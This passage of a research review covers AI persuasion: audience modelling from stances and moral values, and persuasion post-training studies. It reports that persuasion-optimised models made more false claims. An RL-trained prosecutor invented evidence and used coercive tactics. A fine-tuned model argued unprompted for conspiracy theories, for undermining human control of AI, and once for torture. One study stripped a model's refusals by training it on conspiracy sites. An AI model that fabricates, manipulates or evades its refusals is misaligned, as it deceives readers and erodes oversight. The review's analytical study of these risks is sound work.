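A rival explanation is that a few stances are weak evidence of what a person thinks on other topics. If so, better lists should help when the topic is one of the big issues, because the profile then contains the answer, and should help less as the topic gets further from those issues. Alshomary leans toward this explanation in the thesis, calling the relation between issue and topic crucial and noting that a stance on aliens would reveal little about a person's view of abortion.

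The crowd results by relatedness give some evidence on both. Each entry is the percentage right, wrong and undecided.

| Claims | Topic is the issue | Probable connection | Possible connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, no beliefs | 50 / 50 / 0 | 55 / 31 / 14 | 27 / 20 / 53 |
| GPT-2 with automatic list | 35 / 38 / 27 | 59 / 41 / 0 | 13 / 13 / 74 |
| GPT-2 with hand-cleaned list | 50 / 31 / 19 | 61 / 28 / 11 | 25 / 18 / 56 |
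| The users' own claims | 38 / 42 / 19 | 64 / 27 / 9 | 27 / 19 / 54 |

When the topic was the issue itself, the system had the user's stance and only needed to express it. With the automatic list, it still misled readers slightly more often than it informed them. Uninformative stances can't explain this result, but bad lists can, and cleaning them helped. The steering method might also explain it, because it favours certain words without controlling whether the sentence affirms or denies them.

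For topics with only a possible connection, readers were undecided about more than half of the claims, whether a person or a model had written them. On these topics, the hand-cleaned version and GPT-2 without beliefs both did about as well as the human authors. This fits the rival explanation, since a better list could apparently add little.

Neither explanation accounts for the strangest result in the table, which is that when users wrote about an issue on which they had stated a stance, readers guessed that stance wrong more often than right. This may be partly because the claim detector sometimes picked the wrong sentence from a user's argument. Some debaters may also have argued for a side they did not hold. Whatever the cause, the human claims are a poor upper bound for judging the generated ones. Each column is also based on about 30 cases, with a sampling error of around 9 points.

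### How much stances reveal about other topics

Later studies tested the rival explanation more directly, by predicting people's stances without generating any text. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on votes from Debate.org to place opinions close together in a mathematical space if the same people tended to hold them. They then predicted that a user would choose whichever side of a new debate was closer to the user's earlier opinions. The predictions were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always picking the more common side. Accuracy dropped to about 50 percent when both sides of the new debate were far from anything the user had voted on.

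Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, gave nine language models an average of 16 earlier stances per user from the same site. The models' average F1 score for predicting later stances rose from 50.5 to 56.5 percent. On religion it rose from 50.0 to 62.3, but on education only from 49.1 to 51.7. The models were small, and stronger ones might do better. But the data also limits the scores, because people's opinions aren't fully consistent and many debates on the site are about topics such as superheroes.

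*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly when one opinion helps to predict another. It used a survey of 564 Americans and sorted 64 topics into nine groups of opinions that tend to go together. Language models then played individual respondents. When ChatGPT received only a person's demographic details, its answers were off by an average of 1.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding one of the person's real opinions from the same group as the topic being predicted reduced the error to 1.34, while adding one from a different group reduced it only to 1.67.

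Together, these studies support a moderate version of the rival explanation. A user's known stances help predict their stances on other topics, mostly neighbouring ones. A generator that had to infer a user's side on a new debate, and did so as accurately as Lee and colleagues' model, would pick the wrong side about 40 percent of the time, even if it expressed that side perfectly.

A model may also fail to use information that the profile does contain. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, predicted whether Debate.org voters were pro, con or undecided on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Crowd workers who read descriptions of the voters were right 39 percent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 43 percent. Adding the voters' stances on the big issues to GPT-4's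 prompt made no clear difference, but a conventional classifier trained on the voters' traits and stances reached 55 percent. Its advantage may be partly trivial, because the big issues include all three debated topics.

Noisy word lists and uninformative stances were probably both problems in 2021. The uninformative stances are the more serious problem in practice. Anyone can replace a bad word list, and a current model does not need one, but better writing cannot recover an opinion that the profile does not predict.

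### Persuasion and replication

Since Alshomary and colleagues measured only belief match, the persuasive effect of these claims is unknown. A claim that readers correctly attribute to an environmentalist might persuade environmentalists, bore them or annoy them. (Alshomary's later experiment with moral framing did ask readers which arguments they found effective.)

There seems to be no published replication of the 2021 experiment, although the code and the Debate.org data are public. Newer systems take other approaches to the same goal. In *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026), a language model writes out an audience's likely positions, motives and values before it plans an argument. This method beat simpler ways of prompting the same models, but the judge was another language model, GPT-5.4, and the resistant readers in a further test were simulated. ARGUS infers its audience from the topic and the side it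 has to argue, not from data about any particular person, so the results don't show whether knowing someone's stances on other issues helps in writing arguments for them.

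## Describing an audience by morals, values or a profile

A list of stances records a person's conclusions but not the reasons for them. In *The Moral Debater*, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) instead described audiences by their moral values, hoping these would supply the reasons. They also asked liberals and conservatives how effective the arguments were. The 2021 claims, generated from stance vectors and word lists, were never tested this way. Newer systems describe the audience in free text, as a demographic profile, or as a point in a mathematical space.

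### Five moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, people judge controversial issues largely by intuitions that come from five basic concerns. Care is about kindness and avoiding harm, and fairness is about justice, rights and equality. Loyalty means solidarity with one's group, authority means respect for tradition and hierarchy, and purity means treating some things, such as religion or the human body, as sacred. In large surveys, liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weighed all five more evenly, leaning somewhat towards loyalty, authority and purity.

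Using the theory to model an audience assumes that a few values shape a person's opinions on many topics. If so, a person's five scores are enough to choose a suitable reason, even on a topic the person has never considered. An opponent of nuclear power who values purity might respond to an argument about clean air, while one who values fairness might respond to an argument about cheap electricity for poor households.

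### Arguing from the other side's values

In 2015, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this idea in six studies of Americans. The first two showed that people rarely argue this way without help. When 93 liberals wrote arguments for same-sex marriage to convince conservatives, 74 percent appealed to liberal values and 9 percent to conservative ones. When 84 conservatives wrote arguments for making English the official language to convince liberals, 70 percent appealed to conservative values and 8 percent to liberal ones.

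In the other four studies, participants read one of two or three articles, chosen at random, and then gave their opinions on a five-point scale. Some read that health coverage is a human right, an appeal to fairness. Others read that uninsured people mean more infected and diseased Americans, an appeal to purity. Support for Obamacare was 0.38 points higher among conservatives who read the purity article than among those who read the fairness article. Conservatives' support for same-sex marriage was 0.58 points higher among those who read about proud, patriotic gay couples than among those who read about equal treatment. Liberals' support for military spending was 0.52 points higher when the article presented the army as a way out of poverty rather than a source of national unity.

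Two of these studies also included articles on unrelated subjects, such as the history of skiing. The reframed arguments did better than these articles by 0.52 and 0.42 points, so the gains can't all come from the usual arguments putting people off. A "conservative" in these figures is someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, and the samples leaned left. In the health care study, that is about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, so the results mostly apply to mild conservatives.

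Later results are mixed. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of experiments, reports that moral appeals can work well when they fit the audience's ideology. But in some of the experiments, non-moral appeals did as well or better, and moral ones sometimes backfired with people who knew little about the issue or resisted the message on ideological grounds. *Green and Good* (2024) tested five moral frames for climate messages in a preregistered study of 715 American adults. Matching the frame to a person's values did not make the message seem more effective or raise support for climate policy, but a mismatched frame made it seem less effective. If this holds generally, a system that tailors messages to an audience's guessed values would gain little, and its wrong guesses would make the messages seem less effective. *Putting morality to work*, a dissertation on messages to conservative Christians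 about COVID-19 boosters and sex education, found that appeals based on moral foundations may sometimes provoke more anger and counter-arguing.

It is also unclear why reframing works when it does. *The Puzzle of Moral Foundations Theory*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that part of the effect may come from cues about the source, since people are more open to someone who seems to share their politics. If so, a text generator could get some of the effect on conservative readers by sounding conservative, whatever values its argument appealed to.

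### How the Moral Debater chooses sentences

The Moral Debater extends Project Debater, IBM's retrieval system, with a classifier that detects morals in sentences. A user gives it a topic, a side and a set of morals, and it builds an argument from newspaper sentences that fit all three.

The only collection of arguments with hand-labelled morals had 220 entries, too few for training, so Alshomary and colleagues created labels automatically. They took the Reddit arguments that Schiller and colleagues had marked with aspects, looked up each aspect in a lexicon that links morals to Wikipedia concepts, and gave the argument the matching moral. For example, an argument about school uniforms that mentions obedience would be labelled "authority". This produced 230,000 labelled texts.

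Many of the labels are doubtful. For example, a sentence about an "intertribal coalition" that wanted a new standard for national monuments has the label "loyalty". When two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 texts, both accepted the labels for only 44 percent of them, though at least one did for 77 percent. The labels also depend heavily on the topic. "Authority" accounts for 54 percent of the labels on marijuana legalisation but 2 percent on nuclear energy, so a classifier could do fairly well in training by associating any mention of drugs with authority.

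On the 220 hand-labelled arguments, the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.40 over the five morals. This is low, though higher than the 0.28 scored by both a word-counting method and a classifier trained on tweets. Its precision was 0.21 for loyalty and 0.23 for authority, so when it assigned either label, it was wrong nearly four times out of five.

To build an argument, the system runs four searches on the topic, each returning 10,000 sentences. It discards every sentence in which the classifier finds no moral, or finds one the user did not ask for. Project Debater's components then turn the remaining sentences into an argument for the requested side, with a paragraph on each theme.

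A request for an argument against globalisation based on loyalty, authority and purity produced a text about old traditions losing ground to "individualistic and market friendly ideas". A request based on care and fairness produced one about gender inequality and harm to indigenous peoples. Poverty was also one of the first text's four themes, though it sounds more like a concern of care or fairness.

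### Three liberals and three conservatives

Alshomary and colleagues chose ten of the big issues from Debate.org and had the system write 60 arguments, three for each side of each issue. Of each three, one was meant to appeal to care and fairness, one to loyalty, authority and purity, and one to no particular morals.

The readers were Americans with experience in writing and editing, recruited on the freelancing site Upwork. A political quiz from the Pew Research Center identified three as solid liberals and three as core conservatives. Each reader read all 20 sets of three arguments and ranked the arguments in each set by how effective they seemed. An effective argument was one that strengthened the reader's position if the reader already agreed with its side, or challenged that position if not.

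The table shows the mean ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. It also shows which morals two of the researchers marked in passages of the arguments.

| Morals requested | Care and fairness found | Loyalty, authority and purity found | Mean rank, liberals | Mean rank, conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care and fairness | 53% | 47% | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 33% | 66% | 2.17 | 2.23 |
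| None | 32% | 68% | 2.03 | 2.13 |

Across all six readers, the care and fairness arguments had a mean rank of 1.72, compared with 2.08 for arguments with no requested morals. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.17 to 0.57. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 rankings came from only six people, and one person's rankings are likely to resemble each other.

A simple matching theory predicts that liberals will prefer care and fairness and conservatives will prefer the other three morals. The liberals did as predicted, but the conservatives also preferred care and fairness, and by a wider margin than the liberals.

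The paper's main claim is that moral framing matters most when an argument challenges the reader. Care and fairness arguments did have a larger advantage over those with no requested morals when they challenged the reader, rising from 0.07 to 0.40 ranks for liberals and from 0.29 to 0.64 for conservatives. (The paper's pooled figures for this comparison repeat the conservatives' results, apparently by mistake.) The evidence for loyalty, authority and purity is very weak. Among conservatives, challenging arguments written for these three morals ranked 2.19, compared with 2.22 for those with no requested morals.

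### Why conservatives preferred care and fairness

The most likely explanation is that the system never gave them a real alternative. Arguments written for loyalty, authority and purity contained these morals 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for arguments with no requested morals. Loyalty rose from 4 to 10 percent, but authority, the largest category, fell from 54 to 47 percent. Newspaper sentences on public controversies often mention laws, governments and courts, so the system may find authority even when no one requests it. Alshomary and colleagues took the distribution as support for their method, but they compared the two controlled versions with each other, which hides how similar one of them is to the arguments with no requested morals.

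The control over care and fairness did raise their share, from 32 to 53 percent. The study is therefore a reasonable test of adding care and fairness to an argument, but it hardly tests whether conservatives respond to conservative values.

The arguments may also have differed in quality. The two researchers rated how argumentative the texts were on a five-point scale, giving 3.8 to the loyalty, authority and purity arguments and 4.2 to the care and fairness ones. In 75 percent of answers to a follow-up questionnaire, readers said that knowledge, rather than agreement with their own views, was the main influence on their rankings. The same share of answers favoured arguments with unfamiliar information.

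Another possibility is that the conservatives valued care. The researchers inferred the readers' morals from political ideology and never measured them. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues measured people's morals in three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people, and found that care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages matched to each person's actual top value brought modest gains. If this pattern holds beyond climate change, party is a poor guide to an individual's strongest value. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a paper on a field experiment with canvassers, similarly notes that campaigns have trouble predicting which moral values matter to which citizens.

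### Values in free text

ARGUS, which Hu described in August 2026, begins by having a language model describe the people who hold the opposite view, without using a fixed list of values. The description has two parts. An *opponent model* lists positions they probably hold, the belief or motive behind each, and the themes that stir their emotions. A *value model* lists what they care about, in phrases such as "desire for personal safety", and ways to reconcile the argument with those values.

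In one example, ARGUS had to argue against the claim that hate speech is free speech. The opponent model listed fears that the government would censor speech and that powerful people would define hate speech in ways that silence unpopular people. The value model listed free expression and distrust of central authority. It also included a suggestion to present the argument as a defence of free speech, on the grounds that hate speech silences minorities.

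A planner then uses both parts to divide the argument into two to four subtopics. For each, it chooses a main means of persuasion (logic, emotion, credibility or evidence), anticipates an objection, and searches the web if the point needs support. When the task was to argue that self-driving cars have safety algorithms, the opponent model predicted that readers would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so the planner put a definition first and evidence from testing second. Another component writes the text, and the last one scores the draft and revises its weakest features.

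This description is much more detailed than five moral labels, and it can vary by topic. But it assumes that a language model can work out people's reasons from the side they take. Two opponents of nuclear power, one worried about cost and the other about accidents, would get the same description and the same argument. Hu acknowledges that the description of the audience is plausible but not verified.

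### Who judged ARGUS

Most of the evidence comes from judgements by GPT-5.4. It compared arguments from ARGUS with those from four simpler methods, on 30 inputs from each of three debate collections. Hu ran the comparison with three different models writing the arguments, and ARGUS had the highest rating in all nine combinations of model and collection. GPT-5.4 also took the role of a sceptical reader and rated from 1 to 10 how far each argument changed that reader's mind. When GPT-5-mini wrote the arguments, those from ARGUS averaged 7.75, and those from a single instruction to write persuasively averaged 7.35. The gap was wider for the other two models, at about 0.5 and 0.8 points.

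In a smaller human evaluation, three students of computer and data science ranked the arguments from all five methods on 30 propositions. ARGUS had the best average rank and the most first places, but the students often disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.242 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). They were also not the audience that ARGUS had described. They ranked arguments by overall preference, whether or not they held the view being argued against, and Hu did not measure whether they changed their minds.

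The most useful test for this topic removed one component at a time. Removing the audience model lowered the ratings least, removing the planner lowered them more, and removing the final revision lowered them most. GPT-5.4 was again the judge, and it may favour revision for reasons that people do not share, since the revising component also relies on a language model's scores. Hu concludes from the students' comments that people give more weight to storytelling and a natural style than model judges do.

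The means of persuasion correlated with persuasion scores on only one of the three collections, the posts from ChangeMyView. There, arguments with more emotional subtopics tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.31) and those with more appeals to credibility higher (0.21). This doesn't show that emotional appeals made arguments less persuasive, because the planner may have chosen emotion for the most resistant audiences.

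### Personas and profiles

A simpler method is to put a description of a person into the prompt. A *persona prompt* tells the model whom to imitate, and a *profile prompt* describes the person the model is writing for or making a prediction about. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which changing the persona significantly altered how persuasive a model's text was. But a persona describes the speaker rather than the audience, so telling a model to write as a retired farmer does not ensure that farmers will find the text convincing.

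Describing an audience by demographic profile assumes that people in the same groups hold similar opinions. Malone and colleagues had nine models predict Debate.org users' later stances from their earlier ones. They also tried giving the models each user's age, gender, education, income, religion and political leaning, either instead of the earlier stances or along with them. The scores are F1 percentages, and random guessing would give about 50.

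| Information in the prompt | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.5 |

Adding demographics to stances improved predictions by only 1.3 points on average, so the two kinds of information largely overlap. Demographics helped more than earlier stances on politics and religion, where opinions follow group membership. They added little on sports and entertainment, where earlier stances were more useful. In some categories, using both made the predictions worse than using one alone.

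One printed example shows a risk of profile prompts. The profile describes a 23-year-old agnostic libertarian and lists a few sceptical opinions about God. The model correctly recognised the scepticism but then reasoned from the user's "established atheism", which isn't in the profile. An argument based on this mistake might attack a position the reader does not hold.

Even Phi-4, the best of these small models, was only 11 points better with all the information than with none.

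### Picking up cues from a person's writing

A system may not need a profile if it can read what the person has written. Dönmez and Falenska cite earlier research in which language models inferred psychological traits from social media posts. In their own study, they gave models political posts from ChangeMyView, with no description of the writer, and asked for a reply that would change the writer's mind. They used classifiers to detect nine kinds of social intent in the replies, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or expressing conflict.

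Earlier work found that replies on the forum succeed more often when they match the intent of the original post. The models' replies also matched it, and GPT-3.5-turbo's did so more strongly than the human replies that changed the original poster's mind. This suggests that models adapt to a reader without being told to, perhaps because training on human preferences rewards them for it.

However, some of what looks like adaptation does not depend on the reader. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust regardless of the post's topic, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Among the successful human replies, trust was the second rarest of the nine intents.

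Crowd workers judged the model's reply more likely than the successful human reply to change the author's view in 83 percent of cases. However, the workers were guessing how someone else would react, and the only recorded reactions came from authors whom the human replies had convinced. The three models were also old and fairly weak, so the study is better evidence that the habit exists than of how well current models understand people.

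### The charge of reductionism

Alshomary makes the most direct criticism of the moral and stance-based models, calling them "reductionist" because they reduce "the rich human condition" to five foundations or a set of stances. The thesis suggests learning a representation of the audience directly from people's texts or other data, without deciding in advance which categories matter. But nobody could then explain why the system aimed a particular argument at a particular audience.

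The belief space that Lee and colleagues built from Debate.org votes is a good example of such a representation. Each opinion is a list of 768 numbers, which is a point in the space, and a person is the average of their known opinions:

u = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N) ÷ N

The prediction for a new debate is always the side nearer to u. Its reliability depends on how much further away the other side is:

d* = (larger distance − smaller distance) ÷ smaller distance

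If the two sides are at distances 20 and 21, d* is 0.05 and the prediction is little better than chance. If they are at 20 and 50, d* is 1.5 and people almost always choose the nearer side. Since the predictions were right only 59 percent of the time overall, most debates must have had sides at similar distances.

The model had no predefined categories, and some of those it found go beyond politics. The main axis separates Democrats from Republicans and Christians from atheists, while views on Harry Potter and Twilight form clusters along other axes. Opinions on a smoking ban don't line up with the main axis, so a model based on party alone would not capture what they have in common with other opinions.

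The improvement in fit is modest so far. Training on the votes added 2.5 points to the language model's original accuracy of 56.5 percent. The trained model also does worst with the people Alshomary was most concerned about, such as liberals with some conservative stances. Its predictions became less accurate the more widely a person's opinions were scattered in the space. Averaging those opinions into a single point also simplifies the person, and for someone with an unusual mix of opinions, that point may be far from all of them.

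Some explanation is still possible, since a developer could list the earlier votes that placed a person near one side of a debate. That would explain the prediction, but not what the person cares about or why a particular reason should appeal to them. ARGUS does give reasons in plain English, but nobody has checked them against a real person. Moral labels can be just as wrong, as the conservatives' rankings suggest, but they are much easier to dispute than a position in 768 dimensions. Someone who receives an argument about tradition because a system assumed that they value authority can reply that they don't.

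## Training models to persuade instead of to imitate arguers

Fine-tuning on debate posts teaches a model to write text that sounds like an argument, and belief-based generation aims to match a person's stances. A model could also be trained to change readers' attitudes, but this requires a record of what people thought before and after encountering an argument.

*Persuasion post-training* is further training that rewards a model for changing people's attitudes, or for writing text predicted to change them. Developers apply it to a model that can already hold a conversation.

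### From recorded conversations to a persuasive model

The simplest method is imitation. A developer collects conversations between people and a model, keeps those in which people changed their minds most, and fine-tunes the model on them with the usual next-token loss. The model then copies everything about these conversations, including features that didn't help change anyone's mind.

Another method is to train a *reward model*, which takes a conversation so far and predicts how much the person's attitude will change. The persuading model writes several candidate replies at each turn, the reward model scores them, and the person sees only the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-k selection, and it leaves the persuading model's weights alone. If persuasiveness and predicted scores both follow a bell curve, the average gain per reply is

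gain = m × r × σ

Here σ is how much the candidates differ in true persuasiveness, r is the correlation between predicted and true persuasiveness, and m depends on the number of candidates. The value of m is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so extra candidates soon add little. The method also achieves little if the candidates are about equally persuasive, and nothing if the reward model's predictions are unrelated to true persuasiveness.

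Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model writes replies, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that got high rewards. This can lead it to write replies it would almost never have written before, whereas best-of-k can only choose among replies the model would have written anyway.

### The largest trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested imitation and reward models on real people. The study had 76,977 participants in the UK and covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

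Each participant received an issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a particular stance. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

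The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which makes the conversation 41 percent more persuasive. A month after one short conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant:

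| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
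| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when they had all received the same conversational training. Among commercial models, whose developers train them in different and undisclosed ways, the link between size and persuasiveness was too uncertain to establish. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.19-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to OpenAI's post-training, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed.

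### What worked and what did not

Hackenburg and colleagues tested imitation by fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this made no clear difference to their persuasiveness. Using a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, worked much better. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o.

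Commercial models gained less from the same method. They gained nothing in one experiment (−0.08 points) and 0.80 points in the next. The researchers suspect that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter, which is the small-σ case in the formula. The researchers also point out that the reward model could only choose between replies written under the same instruction. The gains might have been larger if it could have switched approaches mid-conversation, for example from storytelling to statistics.

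Personalisation did little in any of the forms they tried. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned on conversations with personal details, and gave the reward model the person's age, gender, education, party and other details. No version added more than one point. But even a model with no profile could read what the participant wrote during the conversation and respond to it, so this comparison measures the value of a profile on top of that. (Other trials of personalisation used different designs.)

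The model followed one of eight instructions in each conversation. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the model first drew out the person's views. This counts against the idea behind the Moral Debater, though the model had to guess each person's values and may often have guessed wrong.

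The instructions that worked best also produced the largest number of checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a persuasive gain of 0.30 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between their conditions. They randomised the instructions but not the claims, so the number of claims may partly reflect something else, such as detail or apparent expertise. The advantage of facts may also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), prompts that asked for information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

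### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, then used a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent of the claims met that threshold. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. The August version of GPT-4o wrote all 198 messages, so this check doesn't cover the less accurate models.

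Most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The instruction to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from the March version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 percent. It lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points but did not make them more persuasive.

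The number of inaccurate claims rose proportionally more than their percentage did, because conversations also contained more claims overall. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. That works out to roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. Accurate claims also increased, from fewer than 8 to about 15.

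The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive (−0.73 points, not significant). The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which carried out the trial with several universities, offers another explanation: a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. If this is right, a system that checked its claims before sending them might be nearly as persuasive, at least until it ran out of true things to say, but the trial did not include such a system.

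Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a developer could achieve by combining everything. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose conditions were predicted to be most persuasive. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average.

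These are effects on paid participants who had agreed to talk to an AI about politics. Most stayed even though they could leave after two turns, but people who encounter a political chatbot in daily life may not talk to it for nine minutes.

### A smaller study with the opposite result

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that imitation helped and that learning from preferences added nothing. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which removed the remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from a 2024 Anthropic dataset in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it.

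The last stage used the same dataset for preference training. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim if one had moved people clearly more than the other, and trained the model with a method called Identity Preference Optimization:

loss = (log [p(w) / p₀(w)] − log [p(l) / p₀(l)] − 1/(2τ))²

Here w is the argument that persuaded people more and l the one that persuaded them less. The probabilities p come from the model in training and p₀ from the model before this stage. The loss is zero when the model has shifted towards w, relative to l, by a fixed margin set by τ.

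The researchers used an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, to help choose the training settings, but only to classify a model's output as coherent or gibberish. To measure persuasion, they recruited 835 Americans, who read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and gave their position before and after each text. Every model received the reader's demographic details and politics, along with a description of something the reader valued.

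| Source of the texts | Average change in position |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, trained further on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model again, after preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased the change by 0.076, or 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. This is less impressive than it looks because the baseline was a model trained on conspiracy websites, which may not write good arguments about the penny. The extra training may simply have taught it to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues started from models that could already argue when told to, which might be why imitation did not help.

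Preference training added 0.007. With about 175 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.06, so the true benefit could be nearly as large as that of the previous stage. The preference pairs also contained little new information, because they came from arguments the model had already trained on.

The result for GPT-4 is strange. It had a persuasive prompt and the reader's profile, yet it did no better than a neutral text. In the larger trial, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points out of 100. In Dalmiere and colleagues' own follow-up analysis, GPT-4 also did clearly better than the neutral text at low, middle and high starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. They did not preregister the study, and I would not rely much on it without a replication.

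### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A model that has learned to persuade may also start doing so when its user hasn't asked it to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, to respond to each claim with an argument for it. They used the same Anthropic dataset, which covers 56 uncontroversial claims, but removed the 280 arguments designed to be deceptive, leaving about 1,000 honest arguments on harmless topics.

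The test used 600 claims in six categories. A simulated user expressed disbelief in a claim, and the model replied without being told to persuade. Another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user that the claim was true. The table shows how often replies did so in five of the categories.

| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
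| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

One of the plainly harmful claims was that the user should kidnap and torture someone's relative. The original model agreed with the user that this was wrong, but the fine-tuned model called the user's view "deeply troubling" and suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

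A likely explanation is that the model may have learned to argue for whatever claim was under discussion, because every training example paired a claim with a one-sided argument for it. The original model tended to give balanced replies, while the fine-tuned one usually took a side. The test counts only arguments for the claim, so it would miss any increase in arguments *against* conspiracy theories.

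Shifting the model's activations towards an "evil", sycophantic or persuasive character, without retraining, had no consistent effect. But fine-tuning it on deliberately malicious replies raised persuasion attempts on plainly harmful claims from 0 to 82 percent. The 4 percent is small by comparison, and amounts to four claims out of 100 if the six categories are equal in size. The rise on conspiracy theories is much less likely to be noise, though Chang and colleagues tested only one model and one persuasion dataset, and no human checked the judge's decisions.

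An attempt is a property of a text, whereas an effect is a change in a person. If replies that make no attempt leave people's attitudes alone, then

average effect = share of replies that attempt persuasion × average change per attempt

Suppose each attempt moved people by 2 points. Raising the share from 23 to 59 percent would then raise the average effect from about 0.5 to 1.2 points. If the attempts moved nobody, the average effect would stay at zero, and if they annoyed people, it could become negative. Chang and colleagues measured only the share. Their experiment shows that the model became more willing to argue for conspiracy theories. It doesn't show that anyone would believe the model, because the simulated users had no attitudes to change.

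### Reinforcement learning with a simulated juror

Human participants are slow and expensive, which makes it tempting to let another model play the reader. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model acted as juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was essentially

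reward = juror's final probability − juror's initial probability

The smaller of the two main prosecutor models faced a stubborn juror whose probability started at 0.1. It raised that probability by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after 100 training steps. After training, it also invented more evidence, with fabricated claims rising from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication increased in two settings the model had not trained on, a house sale and nutrition advice.

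This is a much larger loss of accuracy than Hackenburg and colleagues found with best-of-k selection. One reason may be that reinforcement learning can move a model far from its original behaviour. Another may be that a software juror accepts made-up claims that a person would question.

Some of the fabrication was unintentional. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor its own invented claims and asked whether they were facts of the case. It became worse at recognising the fabrications as training went on. Training it to recognise them made its accuracy nearly perfect, but it still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

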